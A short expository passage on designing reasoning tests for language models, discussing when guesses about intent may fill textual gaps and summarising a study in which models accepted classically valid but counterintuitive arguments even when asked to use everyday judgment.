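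The two views conflict less if they apply to different steps. Guesses about the writer's intent can fill a gap in the text, such as what Emma buys. They should not change an answer that the text already determines, so a change in the answer caused by a name, a stated opinion or the word "now" is still an error.

Testers have to decide what follows from the text, and logic and ordinary usage sometimes disagree. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 200 short arguments in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* In one argument, the premise is "2 + 2 does not equal 5" and the conclusion is "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside." Classical logic accepts this because it counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true, but most people would reject it. The models almost always accepted arguments of this type. Whether a tester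 marks those answers right or wrong depends on which standard the test uses.

Telling a model which standard to use helps only partly. Ozeki and colleagues used only arguments on which formal logic and everyday judgment disagree, and scored each model by the share of its answers that followed logic minus the share that followed everyday judgment. A model that always followed everyday judgment would score −1. When the prompt asked for everyday judgment, no model scored below about −0.65, and the two GPT-OSS models stayed near zero. For an arithmetic test, choosing problems with the same answer under both readings is therefore safer than relying on an instruction.
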